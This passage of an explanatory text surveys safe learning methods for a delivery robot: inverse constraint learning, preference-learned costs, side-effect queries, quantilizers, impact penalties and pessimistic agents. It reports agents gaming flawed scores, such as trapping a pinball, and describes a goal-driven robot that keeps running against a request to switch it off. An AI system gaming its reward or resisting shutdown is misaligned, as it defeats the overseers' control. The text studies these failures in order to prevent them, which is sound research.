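where N is the number of starts checked, α is the error rate allowed for the predictions and δ is the error rate allowed for the sample of starts. Ma and colleagues used 1,000 runs to set the margins and 2,000 to check the policy, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if all 2,000 starts pass, the formula guarantees only 83 per cent. With the same δ, checking more starts could raise this to at most 85.5 per cent. Checking more starts and also choosing a much smaller δ could bring it close to 90 per cent. To go beyond 90 per cent, the engineer would have to reduce α, which widens the regions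 and makes it harder for starts to pass.

The formula also assumes that predictions are reliable from every starting state, but standard conformal prediction ensures this only on average over starts. The difference matters little when nearly all starts pass. With only average reliability, the guarantee for 2,000 passes would still be about 82.6 per cent.

Ma and colleagues also train policies to do well on this check. They compared their method with five others in seven simulated settings, including lane following and drone flight. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, their method had a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), while none of the others had one beyond 20 steps (1 second). In the drone tasks, some other methods matched its guarantees only because their drones hardly moved. Other methods, including a Lagrangian one, sometimes earned more reward but were much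 less safe.

The guarantee covers the finished policy but not its training. The system starts with random actions and then practises with the policy it has learned so far, so this approach needs a simulator or a closed test site. It also assumes that sensors capture the full state, which is rarely true around people.

### Signs of failure

If there is no safe start, the first trial may already break the limit. A start that is only just safe can prevent the safe set from growing. For example, if the robot's margin at 20 km/h is exactly 1 metre, the formula certifies no higher speed. The practitioner should look for a slower start, such as walking pace, and measure it repeatedly before trying anything else.

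Engineers can sometimes tell from the readings that a smoothness bound is too low. If the margin falls from 3 metres at 20 km/h to 2.2 at 21, it has fallen by 0.8 metres per km/h, so the assumed bound of 0.5 was wrong. The error is found without harm because the robot took a smaller step than the bound allowed. A robot that went straight to 24 km/h might have hit someone. Small steps are therefore sensible at first, even when the formula certifies larger ones, though the margin can still drop suddenly without warning. If the bound is too high, the safe set hardly grows even though every reading is well above the limit.

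The search becomes too large when there are many settings. With ten values for each setting, three settings give 1,000 combinations, but ten settings give 10 billion. The program then takes too long to choose the next trial, or the safe set still covers only a tiny part of the options after hundreds of trials. Fiedler and colleagues offer a version for a moderate number of settings. When the controller is a neural network with thousands of weights, engineers can switch to a simpler controller and tune a few numbers in it, or use a method like ActSafe and accept weaker assurances.

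Delayed harm is harder to notice because each trial looks safe when it ends. Suppose the robot's brakes wear out after 200 trips at 27 km/h. Readings at a speed already certified would drift downwards. SafeOpt handles this badly because its intervals can only get narrower and it never removes a setting from the safe set. New readings may eventually give an interval that doesn't overlap the old one, which should stop the trials. The practitioner can catch the problem earlier by retesting old settings regularly and by making some trials as long as normal use.

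When nobody measures the harm, it doesn't show up in the data. The robot may keep a margin of 2.5 metres at 24 km/h because a child jumped out of its way. The sensor records a good reading, so the algorithm certifies higher speeds. The warning comes from outside the data, perhaps from a parent's complaint or from children who stop using the path. More trials with the same sensor won't help. If nobody can say exactly what a better sensor should measure, the operator has to learn the limit from the people affected.

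## Learning safety criteria from demonstrations, comparisons and questions

People often know safety limits they have never written down. An experienced courier may keep out of an alley without explaining why. A parent who watches recordings of two trips can say which was more alarming, and a caretaker can tell the robot whether it may open a gate. The operator has to turn such evidence into a constraint before an optimiser can apply it.

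### What an unused shortcut shows

Inverse constraint learning uses a known reward and examples of safe behaviour to infer constraints that explain why the people in the examples passed up plans with higher reward.

Suppose the operator follows a courier who likes to be quick. She uses the main road, which takes 14 minutes, rather than an alley that takes 11 or a longer route that takes 18. She would probably use the alley if it were acceptable, so her choice suggests that something rules it out. Her choice gives almost no evidence about the longer route, because she would avoid it even if it were safe.

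A common model puts numbers on this. It gives each permitted plan a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score, and each forbidden plan a probability of zero. If the score is minus the number of minutes, then

P(main road) = e^(−14) / (sum of e^(−minutes) over the permitted routes)

The courier would take the main road on only 4.7 per cent of trips if all three routes were permitted, but on 98.2 per cent if the alley were forbidden. A trip along the main road is therefore about 21 times as likely if the alley is forbidden. An operator who initially saw a 10 per cent chance that the alley was forbidden should raise it to 70 per cent after one such trip and 98 per cent after two. Forbidding the long way round instead would make a main-road trip only about 1.001 times as likely as when all three routes are permitted.

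These figures depend on how much the courier cares about time. If each minute mattered a tenth as much to her, the ratio for the alley would fall from 21 to 1.8. The calculation also treats every trip as independent evidence. A courier who has never noticed the alley will miss it every day, so a hundred of her trips provide little more evidence than one. The operator can check for this by asking her whether she knows about the alley.

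Larger problems have too many plans to compare one by one. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes the usual process, in which a program repeats two steps. It finds the best policy under its current constraints, then adjusts the constraints to penalise that policy's trips while keeping the experts' trips within the limits. For the robot, the first round might forbid the alley, and the second might forbid a path behind the shops that is nearly as fast.

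### Several constraints fit the same trips

The courier's trips suggest that something is wrong with the alley, but they don't show what it is. Each rule in the table explains her behaviour equally well, but the rules have different implications for places where she never delivers.

| Rule | An empty alley in another district | A crowded playground in another district |
|---|---|---|
| Keep out of this alley | Allowed | Allowed |
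| Keep out of all alleys | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Stay a metre away from people | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Go only where the courier has gone | Forbidden | Forbidden |

More trips along the same streets won't show which rule is right, so the learner needs an assumption that favours some rules over others. Inverse constraint learning usually looks for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations. This keeps the robot useful by stopping the learner from always choosing the last rule in the table, which would fit any demonstrations perfectly. But it also favours the first rule, which allows the playground. Papadopoulos and Vouros mention a variant that instead seeks constraints at least as strict as the true ones, with a chosen level of confidence, which seems better when a violation could injure someone.

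Much of the ambiguity disappears if engineers already know the form of the constraint and lack only a number. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, tested this case on four simulated machines, using one expert run for each. One running robot had to stay ahead of position −3.0, and they estimated this limit as −2.98. For a four-legged robot with the same limit, they estimated −2.05, which is stricter than necessary. ICSDICE, an earlier method that they restricted to the same form of constraint, gave −3.99, which would have let the four-legged robot go about one unit past the real limit.

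The inference also assumes that the reward includes everything the expert wants apart from safety. If the courier avoids the alley because she buys coffee on the main road, and the reward omits this, the learner may wrongly infer that the alley is unsafe. Pooling demonstrations from several couriers can help, since one safe trip through the alley by any of them is strong evidence against a general ban. But they may follow different rules. A courier with a bicycle may safely use a path that is too narrow for one with a trolley.

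### Staying close to the demonstrations

SafeQIL, the method that Papadopoulos and Vouros propose, doesn't try to identify the constraint. It trains a classifier to estimate φ(s), the probability that a state s comes from the demonstrations, and treats unfamiliar states as probably unsafe. The score for a step is roughly

R = φ(s) · r(s, a) + (1 − φ(s)) · ln φ(s)

where r is the ordinary task reward. Suppose a step earns a task reward of 1. Its score is 0.89 if φ is 0.9, but 0.15 if φ is 0.5 and −1.97 if φ is 0.1.

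SafeQIL also limits its estimates of future reward when the robot is in a state outside the demonstrations. It finds the nearest demonstrated state and penalises any estimate that exceeds the one for the expert's action there. Without this limit, a large later reward could outweigh the penalty for passing through unfamiliar states.

Scoring each step separately gives the robot an incentive to return to familiar states after a mistake. An earlier method instead multiplies the probabilities of all the steps in a trip. A trip of 100 steps, each 99 per cent likely to be safe, is then rated only 37 per cent likely to be safe, which can make the robot too cautious to be useful.

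Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 demonstrations of people steering a robot with a keyboard in each of four simulated tasks. The table gives the average reward and safety cost per episode. VICRL is an earlier method that infers a constraint, and the last column gives results for a learner that ignores safety.

| Task | People: reward / cost | SafeQIL: reward / cost | VICRL: reward / cost | No safety: reward / cost |
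|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 27.5 / 49 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 58.8 / 392 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 19.5 / 299 |
| Push an object | 7.5 / 0 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 1.5 / 245 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by between 30 and 93 per cent compared with the learner that ignored safety. VICRL had a lower cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, but performed much worse at two of them. The human demonstrators never incurred any cost, and on three tasks they also earned more reward than SafeQIL. On the button task, the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost across training runs was 73, which was larger than the average cost. A policy like this would need further safeguards before anyone used it near people.

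### Constructing the plans that experts passed up

Safe demonstrations contain no examples of what to avoid. ICSDICE fills this gap with recordings of policies that may break the constraint, which are hard to collect if the constraint protects people. Zhang, Chou and Chiu construct the missing examples in a computer. Their method, CF-KKT, learns from the demonstrations how actions change the state. It then makes small random changes to short stretches of expert behaviour and predicts the result. For each changed stretch, it calculates

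advantage = (reward of the changed stretch + value of where it ends) − (the same total for the expert's stretch)

If the advantage is positive, the method treats the changed stretch as a probable violation. The value of the end point matters because a turn that saves two minutes now may lead to a dead end.

This inference is certain if the expert's trip is the best permitted one. If the changed stretch broke no rule, the expert could have followed it and then continued as well as the rules allow. That trip would be permitted and score higher than the best permitted trip, which is impossible.

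CF-KKT trains a neural network c(s, a), whose value should be positive only for violations. For the constructed examples, the loss is the average of

max(0, m − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average of c along the stretch and m is a positive margin. For the demonstrations, the loss is the average of

‖∇L‖² + w₁ max(0, c)² + w₂ (λc)² + w₃ |c|

The first term is small when the expert could gain more reward only by crossing a limit. For example, a courier who always rides at exactly 15 km/h on open paths, although riding faster would save time, is probably at a speed limit. L is the Lagrangian for a single step, with a multiplier λ on the constraint, as in optimisation under known limits. The second term penalises the network for classifying an expert's step as a violation. The third discourages a positive λ where the limit isn't restricting the expert, and the last stops the network from placing every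 demonstration far inside the limit. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ have to be set for each environment. The KKT in the name refers to the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard conditions for an optimum under constraints.

The table shows the percentage of time steps that broke the true constraint when Zhang, Chou and Chiu used the learned constraints to plan routes through mazes or train simulated robots.

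| Task | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | Planner with the true constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle maze | 17.4% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Wide maze | 20.0% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Disk maze | 14.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Zigzag maze | 20.9% | 9.3% | 6.0% |
| Ant | 8.8% | 0.3% | Not reported |
| Blocked ant | 8.2% | 1.5% | Not reported |
| Blocked hopper | 11.1% | 1.8% | Not reported |

Even the planner given the true constraint violated it in three mazes, because its steering cut across corners. Across the study's five robot tasks, CF-KKT reduced violations by 35 to 97 per cent compared with ICSDICE. CF-KKT learned its constraint from 50,000 steps of expert behaviour, whereas ICSDICE used those steps plus 200,000 from policies that could be unsafe. The improvement is large, but at a violation rate of 1.5 per cent, a robot that makes ten decisions a second would still take about one violating step every seven seconds.

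Real experts are rarely perfect. If the courier takes a slow turning out of habit, CF-KKT may treat the faster one as forbidden. CF-KKT also raises the average of c over a whole stretch, although the proof shows only that at least one step breaks a rule, so it can mark harmless steps as violations. Both errors slow the robot without making it more dangerous. The dangerous errors come from limits that never kept the expert from a better score, because no constructed example reveals them.

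### Comparing trips

Judging a trip is easier than performing one, and Li and colleagues learn the constraint from such judgements. The usual way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each trip τ a cost C(τ) and assumes that

P(people prefer τ₁ to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(C(τ₁) − C(τ₂)))

If one trip's cost is 1 higher than another's, the formula predicts that people will prefer the lower-cost trip 73 per cent of the time. The same formula applies to a safety label if the label is treated as a comparison with an imaginary trip exactly at the limit, whose cost is zero.

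Comparisons show which trip is worse, but provide little information about how much worse. This matters when the constraint limits an average. Suppose nine trips out of ten have a true cost of −1 and the tenth, on which one collision leads to several more, has a cost of 15. The average is 0.6, which is over the limit. A learned model might give the bad trip a cost of only 3, which makes the average −0.6, so the policy appears safe. The model still ranks and labels every trip correctly. It already gives a 98 per cent chance that people prefer an ordinary trip to the bad one, so more comparisons of this kind would do little to raise its estimate of the bad trip's cost.

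Li and colleagues therefore require unsafe trips to exceed a higher mark, δ, instead of zero. The loss for a single label becomes

−ln(1 / (1 + e^C)) for a safe trip

−ln(1 / (1 + e^(δ − C))) for an unsafe trip

With δ = 1, the model's confidence that a trip with a cost of 3 is unsafe falls from 95 to 88 per cent, so training pushes the cost up further. They prove that this always gives unsafe trips higher costs than the ordinary loss would, but not that the new costs are correct. In their tests, a δ of 2 overcorrected. During later training, they adjust δ until the model labels the same share of trips unsafe as people do.

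They tested the method on six simulated robot tasks. The table shows the true average cost of the trained policies.

| Task | Limit | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | Li and colleagues' method | Training with the true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Walker | 5 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Goal | 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 20.7 |
| Push | 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 36.2 |
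| Button | 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 38.3 |

Averaged over five training runs, the ordinary model exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks, while the new method stayed within it on all six. But the standard deviation on the pushing task was 3.1, so some runs probably exceeded the limit. Li and colleagues also assume that people's judgements contain no errors or inconsistencies. An operator can test this by showing the same pairs to several people. Frequent disagreement would be a reason to doubt the learned constraint.

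### Repairing a score with comparisons

An operator who already has a proxy objective may not want to start again. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the proxy and learns a correction g for each move:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g

The operator also needs a reference policy, such as the one already in use. A program optimises the current reward, and people compare trips by the resulting policy with trips by the reference policy. The program then updates g and optimises again. This focuses people's attention on whatever the optimiser is currently exploiting.

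Suppose the robot's schoolyard trip scores 10 and the reference trip along the main road scores 4, but people prefer the main road. The correction could add 7 points to the main road trip or take 7 from the schoolyard trip. The method favours taking points from the trip people rejected, and leaves scores alone where the proxy already matches people's preferences. Otherwise, it might reward the reference policy's bad behaviour. If the robot switches to the school car park in the next round, people can reject that too. Each correction may also lower the scores of similar plans that nobody has seen.

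The paper's main safety guarantee is that if a round of repair leaves the optimal policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward. Roughly, if people still preferred the reference policy, the repaired reward would also have to rank it higher, so the unchanged policy couldn't be optimal under that reward.

This holds under demanding conditions. People must make no mistakes and judge trips by how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour. They must compare every possible pair of trips by the two policies, the repaired reward must agree with every comparison, and the program must find the true optimum. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing, and it is little reassurance if the reference policy is unsafe.

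The experiments used simulated comparisons with some random errors, so the theorem does not apply to them. They covered the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulations from Pan and colleagues' work on flawed scores, plus a small grid world. The repaired rewards, which are still proxies, produced better policies than the reference in all four. When the program optimised the repaired reward for longer, performance stayed steady or improved in the traffic and epidemic simulations but eventually fell in the glucose simulation.

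### Asking what the robot may change

An agent can sometimes learn safety criteria by asking its operator. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) describe a robot that has to turn off a switch on the far side of a building. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and others involve moving boxes or opening doors. The robot divides these features into those it may change, those it must not change and those it isn't sure about. It leaves the last group alone until someone gives permission.

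Asking about every item would tire the person, so the method first discards irrelevant questions. It works out the best route for different combinations of answers and keeps only the items that at least one of these routes would change. In the example, it discards one box and one door because no best route changes them.

The robot may then ask one question about at most k items, and the method chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret. A question's regret is how much more the robot could have gained by asking the best question instead. Suppose the delivery robot already has permission to use the main road, and can ask about two of three items: entering an arcade, opening a gate and crossing a grass verge. The verge saves 5 minutes. The arcade saves 4 minutes alone and 6 with the gate, which is no use without the arcade.

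| Question | Worst case | Saving with this question | Saving with the best question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade and gate | Only the verge is allowed | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Gate and verge | Only the arcade and gate are allowed | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Arcade and verge | Only the arcade and gate are allowed | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The robot should ask about the arcade and the verge, even though the fastest route needs the arcade and the gate. In 1,500 simulated trials, this way of choosing questions had the largest advantage over a simpler method that adds items greedily when many items were relevant but only a few could be asked about. The simpler method did about as well when the person was likely to agree to nearly everything.

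A poorly chosen question can waste time but can't make the robot unsafe, because anything the robot hasn't been permitted to do stays forbidden. This is an advantage over learning from demonstrations, where a wrong inference can remove a limit.

The method assumes that the robot starts with at least one acceptable plan. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where it starts with none. The robot asks one question at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. Suppose it has two possible routes, which both cross a courtyard, and one then leaves by a gate and the other by a ramp. The chance of permission is 50 per cent for the courtyard and 60 per cent for each exit. Asking about the courtyard first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both routes. Asking about the exits until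 one is permitted, and only then about the courtyard, takes an average of 2.24.

Both methods need a complete list of features that the person understands. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects (2022)* gives the example of a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its model of the task doesn't include the effect on the rug. Such a robot has no reason to ask about the rug.

### Choosing what to ask of people

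| Source | What it costs people | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Doing the task safely, many times | Prohibitions on better-scoring plans that the expert knew about | Limits that never got in the expert's way |
| Comparisons and safety labels | Watching trips and judging them | Harm that people recognise but can't define | How bad the harm is, and harm that recordings don't show |
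| Comparisons with a reference policy | A new set of judgements after each round of training | Faults that the optimiser is exploiting now | Faults that it hasn't found yet |
| Questions about side effects | An answer for each item | Whether a particular change is acceptable | Anything not on the list |

Questions are best to start with when someone can name the possible side effects, because they take little effort and the robot stays cautious until it gets an answer. Demonstrations are most attractive when they already exist, as with a courier's location records. Comparisons suit harm that people recognise only when they see it.

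In all of these sources, people give evidence about situations they have met, but an optimiser may face others, for instance because conditions change. If roadworks slow the main road to 20 minutes, the 18-minute detour becomes the fastest remaining route, and the courier's trips never showed whether it was safe.

It may also do so because the robot has actions that the expert lacked. Suppose the robot is small enough to drive through a drainage tunnel where children play, but the courier couldn't fit. Her demonstrations then provide no evidence about whether using the tunnel is safe. A learner that wrongly assumes she could have used it will forbid it, but only by accident. A larger action space therefore creates more plans for which the demonstrations provide no evidence.

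The experiments show the same problem. SafeQIL's demonstrators incurred no cost, so every violation by its trained policies happened in a situation that the demonstrations didn't contain. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a cost model trained only on old comparisons produced policies that exceeded the cost limits, with 22.7 against a limit of 20 on the goal task and 37.5 against a limit of 35 on the pushing task. The costs fell to 18.5 and 34.9 when people also judged the new policy's own trips during training.

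The operator should therefore ask people to judge trips by the optimised policy, in a simulator or under supervision, and then stop changing that policy. If the operator trains it further, it can reach situations that nobody has judged, so people will need to make new comparisons.

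## Acting when some safety criteria remain unknown

People can report only the harm they notice. Suppose the delivery robot's ultrasonic sensor distresses guide dogs. People can't hear the sensor, so none of their demonstrations, comparisons or answers reveal the problem, and the operator never writes a constraint for it. Even without knowing what such a harm is, the operator can still restrain the robot in ways that reduce the risk of it.

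### Choosing at random from what people already do

A quantilizer picks an action at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a base distribution of actions that people already consider acceptable. Jessica Taylor proposed the method in 2015. For the robot, the base distribution could be the trips that staff choose when they steer it by remote control. If q is 0.1, the quantilizer ranks these trips by time saved and picks one at random from the fastest 10 per cent. If q is 1, it imitates the staff. As q approaches zero, it acts more like an optimiser limited to trips the staff might make.

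This rule limits hidden harm even though nobody measures it. Let D(a) be the probability that the staff choose trip a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. Discarding the slowest 90 per cent of trips makes each remaining trip ten times as likely, so in general Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. Let C(a) be the trip's hidden cost, in this case the number of dogs it distresses, which can't be negative. Then

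Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q]C(a) = (1/q) Σ D(a)C(a)

The first sum is the quantilizer's average hidden cost and the last is the staff's, so the robot distresses at most 1/q times as many dogs per trip as the staff do. The table assumes that the staff distress one dog per 1,000 trips and that scores follow a bell curve. It gives scores in standard deviations above the staff's average.

| q | Most dogs distressed per trip, on average | Average score |
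|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.67 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 3.37 |

Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the score by about half but allows ten times the harm. At 0.001, the bound is useless if no trip passes more than one dog, because it then permits harm on every trip. That much harm can occur if the trips that distress dogs are also the fastest, because the top 0.1 per cent then contains no others.

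A quantilizer is still safer than an optimiser. In the earlier example of 100,000 plans, where one plan in 10,000 was harmful but scored very highly, an optimiser almost always chose a harmful plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose one at most once in 1,000 trips.

The bound fails if hidden costs can be negative, which means that some trips do unmeasured good. Suppose that on half their trips the staff stop to help people, a benefit of 1 unit, and on the other half they rush past and cause 1 unit of annoyance. Their average hidden cost is zero, and ten times zero is still zero. But stopping takes time, so the fastest 10 per cent of trips are all rushed ones and the quantilizer's average cost is 1. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a bound that allows for this. If the staff's average hidden cost is at most k and no trip does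 more than c units of hidden good, the quantilizer's average hidden cost is at most

k/q + c(1 − q)/q

In the example this bound is 9, which is correct but unhelpful because no trip can cost more than 1. Carey proves that if neither hidden good nor hidden harm is limited, only exact imitation keeps any guarantee.

Other ways of staying close to human behaviour achieve lower scores for the same protection. Best-of-10 selection also makes no action more than ten times as likely, but its average score in the bell-curve example is 1.54 instead of 1.75. Adding a bonus for human-like behaviour to the score is riskier, because the optimiser then usually settles on one action. If people take that action once in a million trips, its hidden harm could become a million times as common.

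Sequential decisions cause a further problem. A robot that applies the rule at each of ten junctions, with q = 0.1 each time, could make one particular route 10 billion times as likely. Applying the rule once to whole trips avoids this, but the robot must then be able to compare them. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

### Where the base distribution comes from

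A quantilizer copies the habits of the people it learns from. If the staff take a path past a guide-dog school on one trip in ten because it is quick, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may take it every time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* constructs an example of the same weakness, in which the proxy overrates an already common output. In this example, an optimiser that stays close to the base distribution still cuts the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.04.

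Carey tested quantilizers on three games with flawed scores, using recordings of people playing them as the base distribution.

| Game | Proxy objective | What the optimiser did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
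| Video Pinball | Game score, with no penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

Quantilizers beat the optimiser in all three games, but imitation did better than quantilizers in two. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilizers outperformed the baselines, which included imitation. The pinball result is the more disappointing of the two because pinball was the only game with a theoretical guarantee. The networks only approximated the top fraction of the recordings, and the guarantee doesn't cover approximation errors.

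*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base distribution to exactly the extent that it is more powerful. For example, if the base is a language model trained on human writing, selecting its rarest and most capable answers also makes it more likely to select one that no well-meaning person would give. A commenter replies that quantilizers should be compared with optimisers, and that they are meant for tasks where the base is safe and light filtering is enough. This is a good answer for parcel delivery, which people already do fairly well, but not for a task at which people succeed once in a million attempts, because q would then have to be about one in a million and the bound would allow a millionfold increase in harm.

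### Aiming for a range

Another way to avoid extreme plans is to stop maximising. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent that receives an aspiration set, a range of acceptable average totals on one or more measures. For instance, a shopper might ask it for ten apples or oranges at no more than €1 each.

Before each action, the agent works out which totals it could still reach. It has some freedom in choosing a candidate action, but if that action alone would take the average out of range, it sometimes takes a counteracting action instead. Dima and colleagues prove that the average totals end up within the range if any policy can achieve this. They assume that the world is finite and never returns to an earlier state, and that the agent knows all the transition probabilities. Including the time in the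 state ensures that no state repeats, but accurate probabilities are much harder to obtain.

A robot can meet its target and still be unsafe. Suppose the operator asks for an average saving of 3 to 5 minutes per trip. Always taking the main road saves 4 minutes and causes no near misses. Crossing the schoolyard on 40 per cent of trips and going the long way round on the rest also saves 4 minutes on average, but causes 0.2 near misses per trip. The robot therefore needs a reason other than the target to prefer the main road.

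Dima and colleagues suggest general criteria that don't depend on knowing what people value. One is to prefer low variation in the total. This favours the main road, because the mixture of routes has a standard deviation of 4.9 minutes. Another is to stay close to a default policy learned from people. A third is to prefer a low disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to. When the result of every action is certain, this is the natural logarithm of the number of action sequences still available. A robot with 20 possible sequences scores 3.0, and one with 20,000 scores 9.9. A lower score therefore leaves the agent fewer ways to do harm later.

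These criteria are also proxies, so minimising them could produce new extremes. Dima and colleagues instead make an action's probability proportional to e^(−β × loss), where the loss combines the criteria and β sets how strongly they count. With β = 2, an agent choosing between two actions with losses of 0 and 1 picks the one with the lower loss about 88 per cent of the time.

They also regard random choice among adequate actions as a safety measure in itself, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This fails if harmful ways of meeting the target are common. If 300 of the 1,000 plans within the range cross the schoolyard, choosing uniformly at random sends the robot there on 30 per cent of trips. In such cases, preventing harm depends mostly on the general criteria. The paper's numerical experiments measure how fast the algorithm finds the policies it needs,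 but not how well these criteria prevent harm.

A modest goal can also conflict with people's interests. Suppose the robot has to deliver 40 to 50 parcels a day, but a school wants it switched off at noon. If it can't deliver 40 by then, every plan within the range keeps it running against the school's wishes, so safety criteria can't select a better one. One answer is to reject such a task before planning begins, but someone has to notice the conflict first. The operator can help by including zero in the range, so that stopping is always acceptable.

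### Penalising side effects

Designers can also keep the original score and subtract a penalty for changing the world. Attainable utility preservation, a well-known method of this kind, judges change by what the agent could still achieve afterwards. Its designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, which have nothing to do with the task and can even be random. The penalty for action a in state s is

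(1/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no action)|

where n is the number of auxiliary goals and Qᵢ is how well the agent could achieve goal i from then on. The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus λ times this penalty.

Suppose the robot can save 8 minutes by pushing a crate into a ditch, or 4 minutes by taking the main road without touching anything. One auxiliary goal is to be at the depot, and pushing the crate doesn't change the robot's ability to achieve it. The other is to have the crate on the pavement, and the robot's ability to achieve this falls from 0.8 to 0. The average change is 0.4, so the main road scores higher when λ is above 10, without anyone having to tell the robot that the crate matters. The penalty also counts increases in ability, so it discourages the robot from acquiring a master key that it doesn't need.

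Like any penalty, this one doesn't cap harm. It can also miss harm that doesn't affect the agent's own abilities. For example, frightening a child or a guide dog may not change the robot's ability to achieve either auxiliary goal, reaching the depot or moving crates.

The result depends heavily on the baseline, which is the state of affairs the method compares the agent's action to. Each of the usual baselines has a drawback.

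| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world when the task began | The robot pays for changes that other people make, so it may stop a resident from moving the crate |
| The world as it would be if the robot had never acted | The robot may take a parcel back after delivering it, because this cancels the effects of the delivery |
| The world if the robot does nothing at this step | If the robot is already rolling towards someone, the collision counts as normal and braking counts as a side effect |

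The formula above uses the last of these. It suits a warehouse robot that is harmless when it stands still, but not a car at speed.

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) criticises impact measures more generally, arguing that they are restricted to fairly simple settings, such as grid worlds, because they require an agent to observe the state of its environment. Osogami still considers research on them crucial, but wants additional safeguards for agents in environments that are not fully observable.

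### Assuming the worst that the evidence allows

A pessimistic agent judges each plan by what might happen under the worst model of the world it still finds credible. Cohen and Hutter (2020) define an idealised version in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent assigns probabilities to many models and updates them as it learns. It selects models from the most probable down until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward among those models is highest.

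This can protect against events that nobody has specified. For example, two models might agree about everything that has happened so far, but in one of them reward drops to zero permanently the first time the robot enters a hospital. Until then, both models fit the evidence equally well, so their relative probabilities don't change. If the model with the drop starts out a thousandth as probable as the other, and the evidence rules out all the rest, it keeps about 0.1 per cent of the total probability. An agent with β = 0.95 ignores it, but one with β = 0.9995 has to include it, so it stays out of hospitals.

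Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any event in a chosen class, designers can set β high enough that the agent will probably never be the first to cause the event. The class can include events that the designers couldn't describe.

An agent like this would hardly try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent asks the mentor to choose an action when it estimates that the mentor could do much better than its own pessimistic plan, or when its worst-case value is zero. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help approaches zero.

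The protection covers only events that have never happened. If the robot, under the mentor's control, has already distressed a guide dog, the theorem doesn't stop it from distressing more of them. The mentor may also cause a disaster first. The true model of the world must be among those the agent considers, which generally means considering far more models than any computer can handle. Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations that need less computation will keep some of the benefit. They also cite an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

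*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to single actions. Suppose several theories are equally consistent with the evidence and one of them is correct, but we don't know which. The average of their predicted chances of harm could be lower than the true chance, but the highest prediction can't be.

Real theories differ in credibility, so Bengio and colleagues multiply each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts. They select the theory with the largest product and use its prediction as the estimate of risk. The table applies this to a robot about to pass close to a guide dog.

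| Theory | Probability | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor is harmless | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| It distresses some dogs | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| It distresses most dogs | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The average prediction, which is the sum of the products, is about 0.028. If the operator accepts a risk of up to 0.05, a program that uses the average lets the robot pass. The cautious rule selects the middle theory and blocks the robot, because that theory's prediction of 0.2 is over the limit.

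The proof takes two steps. The selected theory has the largest product of probability and predicted chance of harm, so the true theory's product can't be larger. Once the evidence has made the true theory the most probable, the selected theory can't be more probable, so its predicted chance of harm must be at least as high as the true theory's. Before that point, the rule can underestimate the risk. If the sensor distresses most dogs, the estimate of 0.2 is far below the true risk of 0.9.

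Bengio and colleagues prove that the evidence will eventually be sufficient if the observations are independent, their source doesn't change, and the true theory had some probability from the start. They don't say how long this takes. A robot that changes its behaviour also changes what it observes, and for such cases they offer bounds that hold only with a certain probability.

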